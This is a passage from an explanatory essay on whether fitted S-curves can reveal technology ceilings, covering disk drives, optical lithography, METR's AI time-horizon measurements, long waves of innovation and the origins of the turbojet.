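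The gap has other possible explanations. The density of a drive also depends on the disk's coating, the electronics and the mechanism that positions the head, so a company could get more from an ordinary head by improving the rest of the drive. Some companies may also have had better ferrite engineers. Ferrite may still have had a ceiling, since the whole industry eventually moved to thin-film heads, but Christensen's evidence shows that a manager at IBM could not have found it by looking at IBM's own curve.

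According to an MIT OpenCourseWare outline of the study, he thought the S-curve applies better to an industry than to a single firm. One reason is that an industry's curve keeps rising after most companies have stopped, because the company that persists longest sets the industry's record. But the industry's curve is only a partial remedy, since all the companies may read the same forecasts and give up at the same time.

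Christensen also found little support for Foster's advice on when to switch technologies. Companies that moved quickly to new component technologies gained no strategic advantage over those that extended the old ones, and new entrants were worse than established firms at developing and using new components. In the companion article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), he found an attacker's advantage only in new arrangements of components.

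Firms can also renew their efforts to improve an old technology after those efforts have declined. James Utterback and Linsu Kim (1985) described how household iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators began to compete with them, and how gaslight became so much better and more efficient that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. Some of this progress may have depended on new knowledge, but competition can hardly have changed the physical limits of these technologies, so manufacturers must have had improvements within reach that they had seen little reason to pursue.

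Foster plotted performance against cumulative effort, which helps distinguish a neglected technology from one that has reached its limit. When work on a technology stops, its curve ends without flattening. But companies rarely publish research spending by technology, so most S-curves use calendar years instead.

### When a firm chooses its own curve

Gans and colleagues go further than Christensen by treating the curve as partly a company's choice. In their model, a company that explores only briefly gets a better product sooner, but its performance levels off below what longer exploration could eventually reach. They conclude that strategy, not physical limits, holds back long-run performance.

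Their main example is two electric-car companies that both started from lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries largely as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a charged one. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and worked on the batteries for years before selling a mass-market model. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than a billion dollars. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Better Place failed for lack of customers, which is little evidence of how far its engineers could have improved a battery.

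A company that explores for a long time can also lose to a competitor. In the 1970s, the biotechnology companies Biogen and Genentech raced to produce human insulin with the new methods of genetic engineering. Biogen's team chose the scientifically richer route, which began with genetic material extracted from human cells. Genentech assembled the DNA from commercially available materials and produced insulin first.

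An experiment by Gustavo Manso and Florian Ederer (2013) provides cleaner evidence because every participant faced the same opportunity. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations, recipes and prices. Gans and colleagues report that 40 percent of participants paid for their average profit over the whole experiment found the best location, compared with 80 percent of those paid only for profit in the second half, whose early failures did not reduce their pay. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from working in a research laboratory, but the result shows that people can settle for less than the best available outcome because of how they are paid.

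In the model of Gans and colleagues, a company may also stop early even when it judges the technology's ceiling correctly, because a better product would replace the one it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose limited exploration has given a company a product worth 60, while full exploration would cost another 50 and yield a product worth 100. A newcomer with no existing product would pay 50 to gain 100. The company would pay 50 to gain only 40, so it stops at 60.

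## Why fitted logistic curves rarely reveal a ceiling

A manager choosing between two fibres needs to know the performance ceiling of each, which is the parameter K in the logistic formula. Data from the first part of an S-curve contain almost no information about K, so the fitted value can be wrong by a factor of ten even though the fitted curve usually passes close to every point.

### Two ceilings behind the same data

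Well before the midpoint, e^(−r(t − t0)) is much larger than 1. The 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula then hardly matters, and

P ≈ K·e^(r(t − t0)) = K·e^(−r·t0) · e^(rt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling K and midpoint t0 is nearly exponential, with growth rate r and a starting level of K·e^(−r·t0). Early data can determine r and the starting level, but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same starting level.

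Take the earlier example, with a growth rate of 0.5 per year, a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10. A second technology with the same growth rate, a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 14.6 starts from almost the same level:

| Year | K = 100, t0 = 10 | K = 1,000, t0 = 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 |

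In year 4, an engineer whose measurements are accurate to 10 percent cannot tell which of the two technologies she is working on. By year 8 the two differ by about a third, but the first has already covered more than a quarter of the distance to its ceiling.

Rearranging the logistic formula shows how faint the early clue is:

P = K·e^(r(t − t0)) · (1 − P/K)

Performance therefore falls below the pure exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology at 5 percent of its ceiling is 5 percent below the exponential. To estimate the ceiling, K, the engineer has to detect that shortfall in noisy data while estimating the exponential from the same data.

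As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), three perfect measurements would in principle determine the whole curve only if the process were already known to be logistic. They describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. Even unlimited, noise-free data from the exponential stretch would fit any sufficiently high ceiling equally well. A logistic fit to a few noisy points from that stretch would still return an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula and the noise.

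### How large the errors are

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) describes how Modis and Alain Debecker measured the error in some 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the noise in each point and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence.

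This result is too encouraging, because forecasters can't check the first condition. They know what share of the curve their data cover only if they know the ceiling. If the fitted ceiling is half the true one, data that appear to reach 60 percent of the ceiling really reach 30 percent. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic, as it was in the simulated data.

Errors in the estimated ceiling grow quickly as the data cover less of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when simulated data came only from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve reaches its midpoint.

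One simulation by Sandberg and colleagues seems to contradict this, but its starting assumptions were centered on the right answer. They drew five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 percent of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Before fitting, however, they assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so the procedure would have given the right answer with no data.

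The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) drew on more than 15,000 of his own fits to historical data to warn that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Noise makes this worse by leaving the procedure more room. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias, with the fitted midpoint falling close to the present and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

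A close fit to past data does not show that the forecaster has chosen the right formula. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth processes, tried to identify each process by how well different models fitted, and concluded that goodness of fit was an inadequate guide. The choice of formula matters because different S-curves imply different ceilings. The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice the level at its inflection point, while that of a Gompertz curve, another common choice, is about 2.7 times that level.

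### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

Solar power is a well-known case of experts repeatedly expecting growth to level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares projections from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. In each edition, the agency expected annual installations to level off or even dip, but they kept growing. If installations grow by 30 percent a year, a forecast of no growth is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

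The agency presents its projections as scenarios based on stated government policies, so some of the gap may reflect later policy changes. Still, a long run of errors in the same direction suggests a fault in the method. The solar record concerns equipment purchases rather than performance, and the agency did not simply fit logistic curves. But it shows that people can make the same error that curve-fitting software produces, by assuming that a trend that must end eventually is about to end now.

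Oil forecasters had a better reason to expect a ceiling, since the amount of oil is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. He was right about the American peak, but world production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues collected decades of later predictions that world production was about to peak, and by 2021 those predictions had fairly consistently failed.

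One reason is that new technology changes how much oil is worth extracting. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) treats oil from hydraulic fracturing as following its own logistic curve. It regards logistic growth as a natural law and attributes departures from it to wars, misguided government decisions and major technological breakthroughs. So many exceptions make the law hard to refute, and it is of limited use for forecasting technology because breakthroughs are part of what forecasters need to predict.

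A disease cannot infect more people than there are, but this limit can be too high to help predict an epidemic's final size. In 2020 Lee, Lei and Mallick fitted a generalised logistic curve to early COVID-19 case counts and estimated that the United States would end with about 1.76 million cases (*Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*). They warned that such early predictions are often futile. The country passed that number by early June and eventually recorded more than 100 million cases. Its population was nearly 190 times the fitted ceiling, so it did little to correct the estimate.

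### Ceilings calculated from physics

Engineers can avoid curve-fitting by calculating the ceiling, K, from physical principles, as Foster suggested for the speed of sailing ships. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined how well this had worked for optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns on chips. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Printing finer lines lets more components fit on a chip.

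A standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the size of the smallest feature:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k1 summarises the rest of the process, including the quality of the resist. In the late 1970s, experts took k1 to be about 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 0.24 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of 1.44 microns. The experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

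The figure for the aperture depended partly on what chip makers needed. A larger lens prints finer lines but reduces the depth of focus, which is the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k1 at 1, that requires 0.5 / aperture to equal 3, so the aperture can't exceed 0.167.

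Both formulas remained valid, but the values the experts had put into them changed. Chip makers learnt to work with a depth of focus only equal to the resolution, which raised the largest usable aperture to 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon were building lenses that earlier designers had thought impossible. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k1 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories, and a k1 of 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.24 microns.

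By the early 1990s, experts had settled on a limit of about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to lose its leading role within three or four years. Engineers passed that limit too. Semiconductor Digest later described them using light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns to print features of 0.07 microns.

Henderson adds that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography on schedule, the original prediction would have looked like correct physics. Historians could have attributed the end of optical lithography to the wavelength of its light, and nobody would have discovered how much better the lenses could become. This was a real possibility, since IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

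Physical limits work as ceilings when the calculation contains no number like k1 that engineers can improve, and when the limit applies to the quantity being forecast. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell made from a single semiconductor can convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. No improvement in manufacturing has overturned this limit. Engineers have exceeded it by stacking a second semiconductor on the first, but that makes a different kind of cell. The limit did little to help predict how many solar panels people would install, which depended mainly on cost and policy.

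When a ceiling is known independently, early data become far more useful. The logistic formula can then be solved for the midpoint:

t0 = t + ln(K/P − 1) / r

In the first example, someone who knew the ceiling was 100 could use the year-4 performance of 4.7 and the growth rate of 0.5 to correctly place the midpoint in year 10. If she wrongly believed the ceiling was 1,000, the same calculation would place it near year 14.6.

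### How METR measures a time horizon

AI capability has no accepted physical ceiling, so disputes about a slowdown often depend on fitted curves. Many of these curves use METR's time horizon, which takes several steps to calculate.

METR first assembles tasks and determines how long each takes a skilled human. Its original study used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate, p, to the human time, t:

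p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Task length is the time a person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

This curve is logistic when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Its ceiling is known in advance to be a success rate of 100 percent, so it is not evidence about whether AI progress will level off. To study progress, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

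The measurements also have large errors. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These revisions are far larger than the shortfall of a few percent that would reveal a distant ceiling.

### Two curves from Wharton

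In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were just as consistent with a plateau. They first fitted a single logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that was right, absolute gains had already begun to shrink. METR's own logistic fit had put the inflection far in the future.

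The data cover almost seven years, and the fitted inflection falls less than six months before the last point, as one would expect from the bias in logistic fits.

Their second model divides capability into the base model, which improves with more data and greater size, and reasoning, the gain from training a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced this kind of reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and reasoning multiplies the base capability. In this model, the base curve has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of staggered logistic curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off.

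The paper compares the models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and measured horizons. The error was 27 for the single logistic curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no units, but the sizes suggest squared minutes, which would mean typical misses of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes.

The single curve scores better partly because of how it was fitted. Suppose a curve predicts 4 minutes for a model that measured 2, and 150 minutes for one that measured 160. In minutes, the second error is five times as large as the first, or 25 times as large once squared. In logarithms, the first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by only about 6 percent, so the first squared error is more than 100 times as large as the second. Measuring error in minutes or hours therefore favours a curve that matches the few most recent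 models, while measuring it in log-hours favours one that is proportionally accurate across all seven years. Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic curve to raw horizons, and METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms, so comparing the two by raw error gives the logistic curve an advantage.

Another of their results shows that the scores are weak evidence about the curve's shape. When they replaced the logistic curves in the two-part model with exponentials, it scored 2,875, far worse than METR's exponential. METR's curve is effectively a special case of that model, with the contribution of reasoning set to zero, so the model would have scored at least as well if they had fitted it to minimise this error. But they fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and that they tested every curve on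 the same data they had used to fit it.

### What the 2026 readings can test

Results from newer models tested the single curve's ceiling, which a fit to old data could not do. METR's longest reading by early June 2025 was about an hour and a half. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice the level of its inflection point, so the single curve's ceiling can't have been much above three or four hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

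METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, the model would have scored just under eight hours on the old tasks. That is still about twice the ceiling of the single logistic curve, which was therefore wrong within weeks of publication.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projections stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off only afterwards. That trend would have risen from just under three hours in November 2025 to about three and a half hours by February, so Opus 4.6 was far above both forecasts. The spring readings show that both were too low, but they can't show whether a plateau would follow in the second half of the year.

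Data from after July would be a better test, but METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new readings, warns that some models may be measured only after a long delay, or not at all. If METR kept the same tasks, its chart could level off because it had no harder tasks left to give the models, even if they kept improving.

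Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", ahead of the solar forecasts and of United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. He notes that the next model released after the analysis was far from the predicted curve. He agrees that every exponential must end, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to end just when someone happens to fit a curve. He argues that anyone predicting a plateau should either model what drives progress, such as the growth of data centres, or explain why they reject the default assumption that a poorly understood trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

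His criticism of the single curve is sound, but he treats the paper as though it made only one forecast. Ge and colleagues had also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is less cautious. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, turns the original question into an assertion, and its abstract still says the inflection point has passed.

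### Four shapes that fit equally well

A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports the claim of fragility better than either Wharton model does. It applies item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. METR treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, while the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, because ability is on a logarithmic scale.

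All four fit METR's data about equally well, but their average forecasts for when AI will reach two much longer horizons differ widely:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The data for this comparison left out METR's oldest models. A commenter from METR objected that some of the shapes would fit poorly if the analysis went back to 2019. After a refit with the older models, the scores remained close, although a single smooth curve did not fit a visible bend in the data well.

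The true uncertainty is wider still, because the reanalysis treats the human time for each task as known. A statistician who works with METR commented that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and the rest were estimates. The data are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for detecting a plateau among the best models.

A forecast of slower progress can also be based on a cause of the slowdown rather than a bend in a fitted curve. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. Developers can increase that share quickly while it is small, but not once it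 approaches the whole budget. This explanation may be wrong, but researchers can test it against spending data before any curve visibly flattens.

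## Whether exhaustion or chance brings the next paradigm

Someone who correctly forecast a plateau would still not know how long it would last, because engineers may find a successor before the old technology levels off or decades afterwards. If successors turn up by chance, a slowdown is no guide to when the next paradigm will arrive. If they come because people start looking for them once the old paradigm is exhausted, a slowdown is a sign that one is coming. If they have to wait for a discovery or tool from another field, a forecaster should watch the neighbouring sciences instead.

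### Three paths for the hazard rate

If successors arrive purely by chance, the hazard rate is constant, and a regime that has lasted forty years is no more likely to end next year than one that has lasted four. In a variant, the hazard is proportional to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers doubles it, however well the old technology is doing. Only effort on alternatives counts, and that can shrink even as the field grows, which some researchers fear has happened in AI.

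If exhaustion induces successors, the hazard rises as progress slows. On a logistic curve, percentage growth falls in step with P/K, the share of the ceiling already reached, so a simple version is

hazard = a + b × P/K

Here a is the hazard for a brand-new technology, and b is the amount that complete exhaustion adds to it. If successors depend on outside science or tools, the hazard stays near zero until the necessary discovery is made, then jumps, whether or not the old technology has slowed.

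The table compares the three for the logistic curve used earlier, with its midpoint in year 10. Here a is 1 percent, b is 9 percent, and the outside discovery comes in year 8. The entries are hazards in percent per year.

| Year | Chance | Exhaustion | Outside discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

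All three explanations give about a two-in-three chance of a successor within twenty years. The chance within the first ten years is a little over 40 percent if arrival is random, 20 percent if exhaustion drives it and 17 percent if it depends on the outside discovery. A successor that arrives in the second decade therefore favours exhaustion over chance by less than two to one, and hardly helps to distinguish exhaustion from an outside discovery.

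A single invention, such as the transistor, can also be explained in more than one way. Bell Labs managers wanted to replace tubes and relays because they could see the limits of these devices, which looks like exhaustion. But the transistor also depended on the quantum theory of solids and on methods for purifying germanium that physicists had developed for wartime radar. Its inventors found the first working version while investigating why a different design had failed.

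Separating the three hypotheses would require yearly records for many technologies, including some whose progress slowed but which never had a successor. The records would need to cover performance, effort on the old technology, effort on possible replacements, and the dates of relevant outside discoveries. If chance governs, the rate at which successors arrive per unit of effort should be unrelated to how the old technology was doing. If exhaustion governs, that rate should rise after returns on the old technology fall. If outside discoveries govern, successors should arrive soon after those discoveries, often with several inventors reaching the same idea independently. Nobody has assembled such records on a large scale. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, still listed among the field's "intricate puzzles" whether new opportunities come mainly from pure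 science or from economic incentives.

### Why researchers stop refining

Economists have been more successful at working out how exhaustion could bring on a new paradigm. Jovanovic and Rob (1990), in *Long Waves and Short Waves*, modelled a choice between exploring for a major discovery and refining an earlier one. The choice depends on two parameters, one describing people's beliefs about what exploration might find and the other the cost of a new discovery relative to that of a refinement.

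A hypothetical example shows why the relative cost of refining and exploring matters. The first refinement of a product returns $5 for each dollar spent, and each later one returns a fifth less than the one before. Exploration costs $10 million a try and has a one-in-five chance of a discovery worth $60 million, so it returns an average of $1.20 per dollar. A company that goes by average returns will make seven refinements and then explore, because the eighth would return only $1.05. If a new instrument halves the cost of exploring, the average return doubles to $2.40 and the company switches after four refinements.

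In the second case, an outside tool leads the company to leave the old technology earlier, while refinement still returns about $2 per dollar. Exhaustion and outside help can therefore both influence the decision to switch. Falling returns can determine when people start looking, but when they find something still depends on chance, because the company needs five tries on average to make a discovery and may need many more.

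Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, added an explanation of why refinement runs out. He pictured ideas as points in a space, with new ideas formed by combining existing ones. Incremental innovation fills the gaps between known ideas, and the unfilled gaps make up what he calls technological opportunity. Drastic innovation opens new gaps. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, summarise the bookkeeping of his later version in two equations:

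change in knowledge = C

change in opportunity = R − C

C is the flow of incremental innovations, and R is the flow of radical innovations, the paper's term for drastic ones. Each incremental innovation adds to usable knowledge and reduces opportunity by the same amount. Radical innovations add opportunity but no immediately usable knowledge.

Made-up numbers can illustrate one cycle of the model. A new paradigm begins with 100 units of opportunity, and researchers use up a tenth of what remains each year. Knowledge grows by 10 units in the first year, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third, and profits fall as these gains shrink. Radical research is costly and risky, so a firm values it only as much as 3 units of refinement a year, and at first nobody does it. In year 13, when refinement would yield only 2.8 units, all the researchers switch to radical work, and knowledge stops growing until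 they succeed. If they open up another 80 units of opportunity, refinement becomes more profitable again and everyone returns to it.

The switch comes with 28 units of opportunity still unused, so researchers can abandon a paradigm before it reaches its ceiling. Larger research teams would use up the opportunity sooner and bring paradigm changes closer together. Changes would also come closer together under the lottery-ticket version of chance, so faster turnover in periods of heavy research spending would support both hypotheses equally.

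Olsson's model also depends on outside discoveries that nobody intended and that were useless when first made. Researchers make a radical innovation by connecting these discoveries to existing knowledge. Without them, falling profits create a demand for a new paradigm, but nobody can meet it.

The all-or-nothing switch follows from Olsson's assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many innovations. Growiec and Schumacher assume diminishing returns instead, so some researchers refine existing technologies while others explore new ones. Depending on the parameters, the economy either oscillates or settles smoothly into steady growth, which means exhaustion can drive the search for new paradigms without producing visible waves. If radical innovation responds too weakly to existing knowledge, opportunities dwindle and growth eventually stops.

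Waves can also occur without exhaustion. Growiec and Schumacher cite a 2001 model by Li in which scientific breakthroughs arrive in sudden jumps and the technological gains from each one diminish. In his review *Long Waves* (2003), Silverberg describes a model he built with Lehnert in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate. Because each innovation spreads gradually through new machinery, the simulated economy still has strong fluctuations lasting 40 to 60 years. All three hypotheses can therefore account for long waves in economic growth, so a test must use the dates of the innovations themselves.

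### Counting innovations in depressions

The German economist Gerhard Mensch made the best-known historical case for exhaustion in 1975. He collected the dates of basic innovations, those that create or transform an industry, and found that they clustered in the mid-1820s, the 1880s and the mid-1930s, near the end of long economic downswings. Inventions were spread more evenly than their first commercial uses. Mensch concluded that firms leave inventions unused while existing products are profitable, and risk using them only when falling profits leave no alternative. Economists call this the depression-trigger hypothesis.

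Clark, Freeman and Soete objected in 1981 to both Mensch's sample and his dates. According to Silverberg, Mensch had drawn on a 1958 collection of case studies that dealt more with invention than with innovation, and its compilers never meant it to be representative. *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005) reports that Clark and colleagues found much weaker clustering, mostly at the start of upswings. Clark and colleagues also argued that the date when an innovation spreads matters more to the economy than the date when it first appears.

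An economist could assign the jet engine to a depression, a war or a boom, depending on which event is used to date it. Its British inventor applied for a patent in 1930 and ran an engine in 1937. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, jet fighters entered service in 1944, and the first jet airliner followed in 1952.

Even a well-dated list will look clustered to the eye. If innovations arrive independently at a steady average rate of μ a year, the probability of exactly j in one year follows the Poisson distribution:

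probability of j = e^(−μ) μ^j / j!

If innovations occurred at random, at an average of two a year, about 29 years out of 213 would have none and about 11 would have five or more. Evidence of clustering requires more variation than this. Silverberg criticises a 1986 study by Kleinknecht and Solomou for using tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution. They also compared periods chosen from an earlier dating of the waves, which can amount to picking periods that had many or few innovations by chance and then testing whether they differ.

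Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, set out to do the test properly. They combined two earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. They used Poisson regression, which treats the yearly counts as random and estimates how their average rate changes over time. Allowing for that change matters because the rate rose substantially over the two centuries. In a similar regression on the same series, de Groot and Franses estimated a trend that, excluding cycles, implies a rise from about 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8.

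Silverberg and Verspagen fitted two distributions to the number of innovations per year: a Poisson, whose variance equals its mean, and a negative binomial, whose variance can be larger. The negative binomial fitted significantly better, even after they allowed for a curved trend, so very productive and very barren years were more common than pure chance would produce. But the clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and a productive year did not make the next one more likely to be productive. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that the data supported only the weakest form of clustering, and that economists who explained long waves by clusters of innovations had stretched the evidence.

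De Groot and Franses analysed the same series and reached a different conclusion. They tried cycles of every length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best, which were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years long. When they tested the five together, three were statistically significant, but the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not (p = 0.11 and 0.34). This is weak evidence, because someone who tries 66 cycle lengths on random data should expect about three to pass the usual 5 percent test. De Groot and Franses also assumed Poisson variation, which makes results look more certain than they are when the true variation is larger.

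Their cycles would not be enough to support Mensch's hypothesis in any case. From 1883 to 1970, innovation peaked when the economy was at its low points, as he predicted, but between 1750 and 1850 the two reached their low points together.

Silverberg and Lehnert found another reason to doubt that depressions trigger innovation. Their measure of innovative activity was almost uncorrelated with productivity growth in the same period but was a good predictor of growth 20 to 30 years later. In their model, the influence ran only from innovation to the economy.

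These results are strong evidence against a regular fifty-year rhythm and fairly strong evidence against the depression trigger. They are much less informative about exhaustion within individual technologies, because a paradigm can be exhausted during a boom. Suppose fifty technologies each get a successor exactly when they are exhausted, after anything from 30 to 70 years. If they started at unrelated dates, the economy would gain about one successor a year at irregular intervals, and a yearly count would look much like chance even though exhaustion had caused every succession.

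Better lists of innovation dates may soon be available. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract the time and place of innovations throughout history from Wikipedia articles. Its published findings concern geography, such as the concentration of innovation in a few countries. A larger list would allow a more sensitive test for clustering, but a test for exhaustion would also need data on the performance of each technology that an innovation replaced.

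### Leaving the piston engine before it slowed

Aircraft with piston engines and propellers were still getting faster in the late 1920s and the 1930s, raising the world speed record from about 319 miles an hour in 1928 to 469 in 1939. Yet during those years Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began work on the turbojet, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the exhaust to push the aircraft forward. Herbert Wagner and Helmut Schelp also started their own projects in Germany.

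In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant attributed the decision to develop the turbojet to a "presumptive anomaly", a failure predicted from science before engineers encounter it. The term also covers cases in which science implies that a very different technology would do much better.

The science in this case was aerodynamics. Theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, and that a propeller would lose efficiency badly once its tips did so. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft while it also moves around in a circle, so by Pythagoras

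(tip speed)² = (aircraft speed)² + (rotational speed)²

At high altitude, sound travels at about 660 miles an hour. To keep a propeller's tips below that speed, their rotational speed must stay below about 643 miles an hour when the aircraft flies at 150, 431 when it flies at 500, and 275 when it flies at 600. The propeller must therefore turn more slowly as the aircraft flies faster, even though the aircraft needs more thrust.

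Whittle wrote about flight at 500 miles an hour in a student thesis in 1928, when British fighters could reach about 150. He was calculating a limit that no pilot had come close to. Other theoretical work had suggested that engineers could make turbines and compressors far more efficient by shaping their blades like wings.

Pure chance is a poor explanation for this. Four people in two countries pursued the same replacement within about a decade, and Constant traces their work to the same body of published theory. A slowdown they had observed cannot explain it either, because piston-engined aircraft became nearly 50% faster after Whittle's thesis. Outside discovery comes closest, but the new science both supplied a missing part and changed what engineers expected of the technology they already had. A hazard rate for this case would have to rise as the predicted limit got closer, and a graph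 of past performance cannot show how close that limit is.

The prediction was broadly right. The piston-engine speed record of 1939 stood for thirty years, and enthusiasts flying heavily modified wartime fighters have since raised it by only about 60 miles an hour. But historians are more likely to study a presumptive anomaly that led to a revolution than one that did not. The limit predicted for optical lithography also came from sound physics, and IBM spent heavily on a replacement that the industry did not need. A predicted limit can lead people to look for a successor even if the old technology does not fail.

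### What outsiders publish when a leading scientist dies

An alternative may also exist for years before anyone seriously tries it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied one reason in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They examined what happened to the small fields of 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active in research.

For each field, the study started with a paper by a leading scientist who had died early and used the medical database PubMed to find others on closely related subjects. It then matched these fields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive, and compared the number of new papers in each before and after the death. The comparison is valuable because an early death is unlikely to have anything to do with whether a field is running out of ideas. Scientists might leave an exhausted field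 at any time, but exhaustion would not explain why they left or entered it just when its leader died.

After the scientist's death, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison. Researchers who had never collaborated with the scientist published about 8 percent more. Their additional papers drew on different earlier literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of these outsiders were new to the field, so the increase did not come mainly from established rivals.

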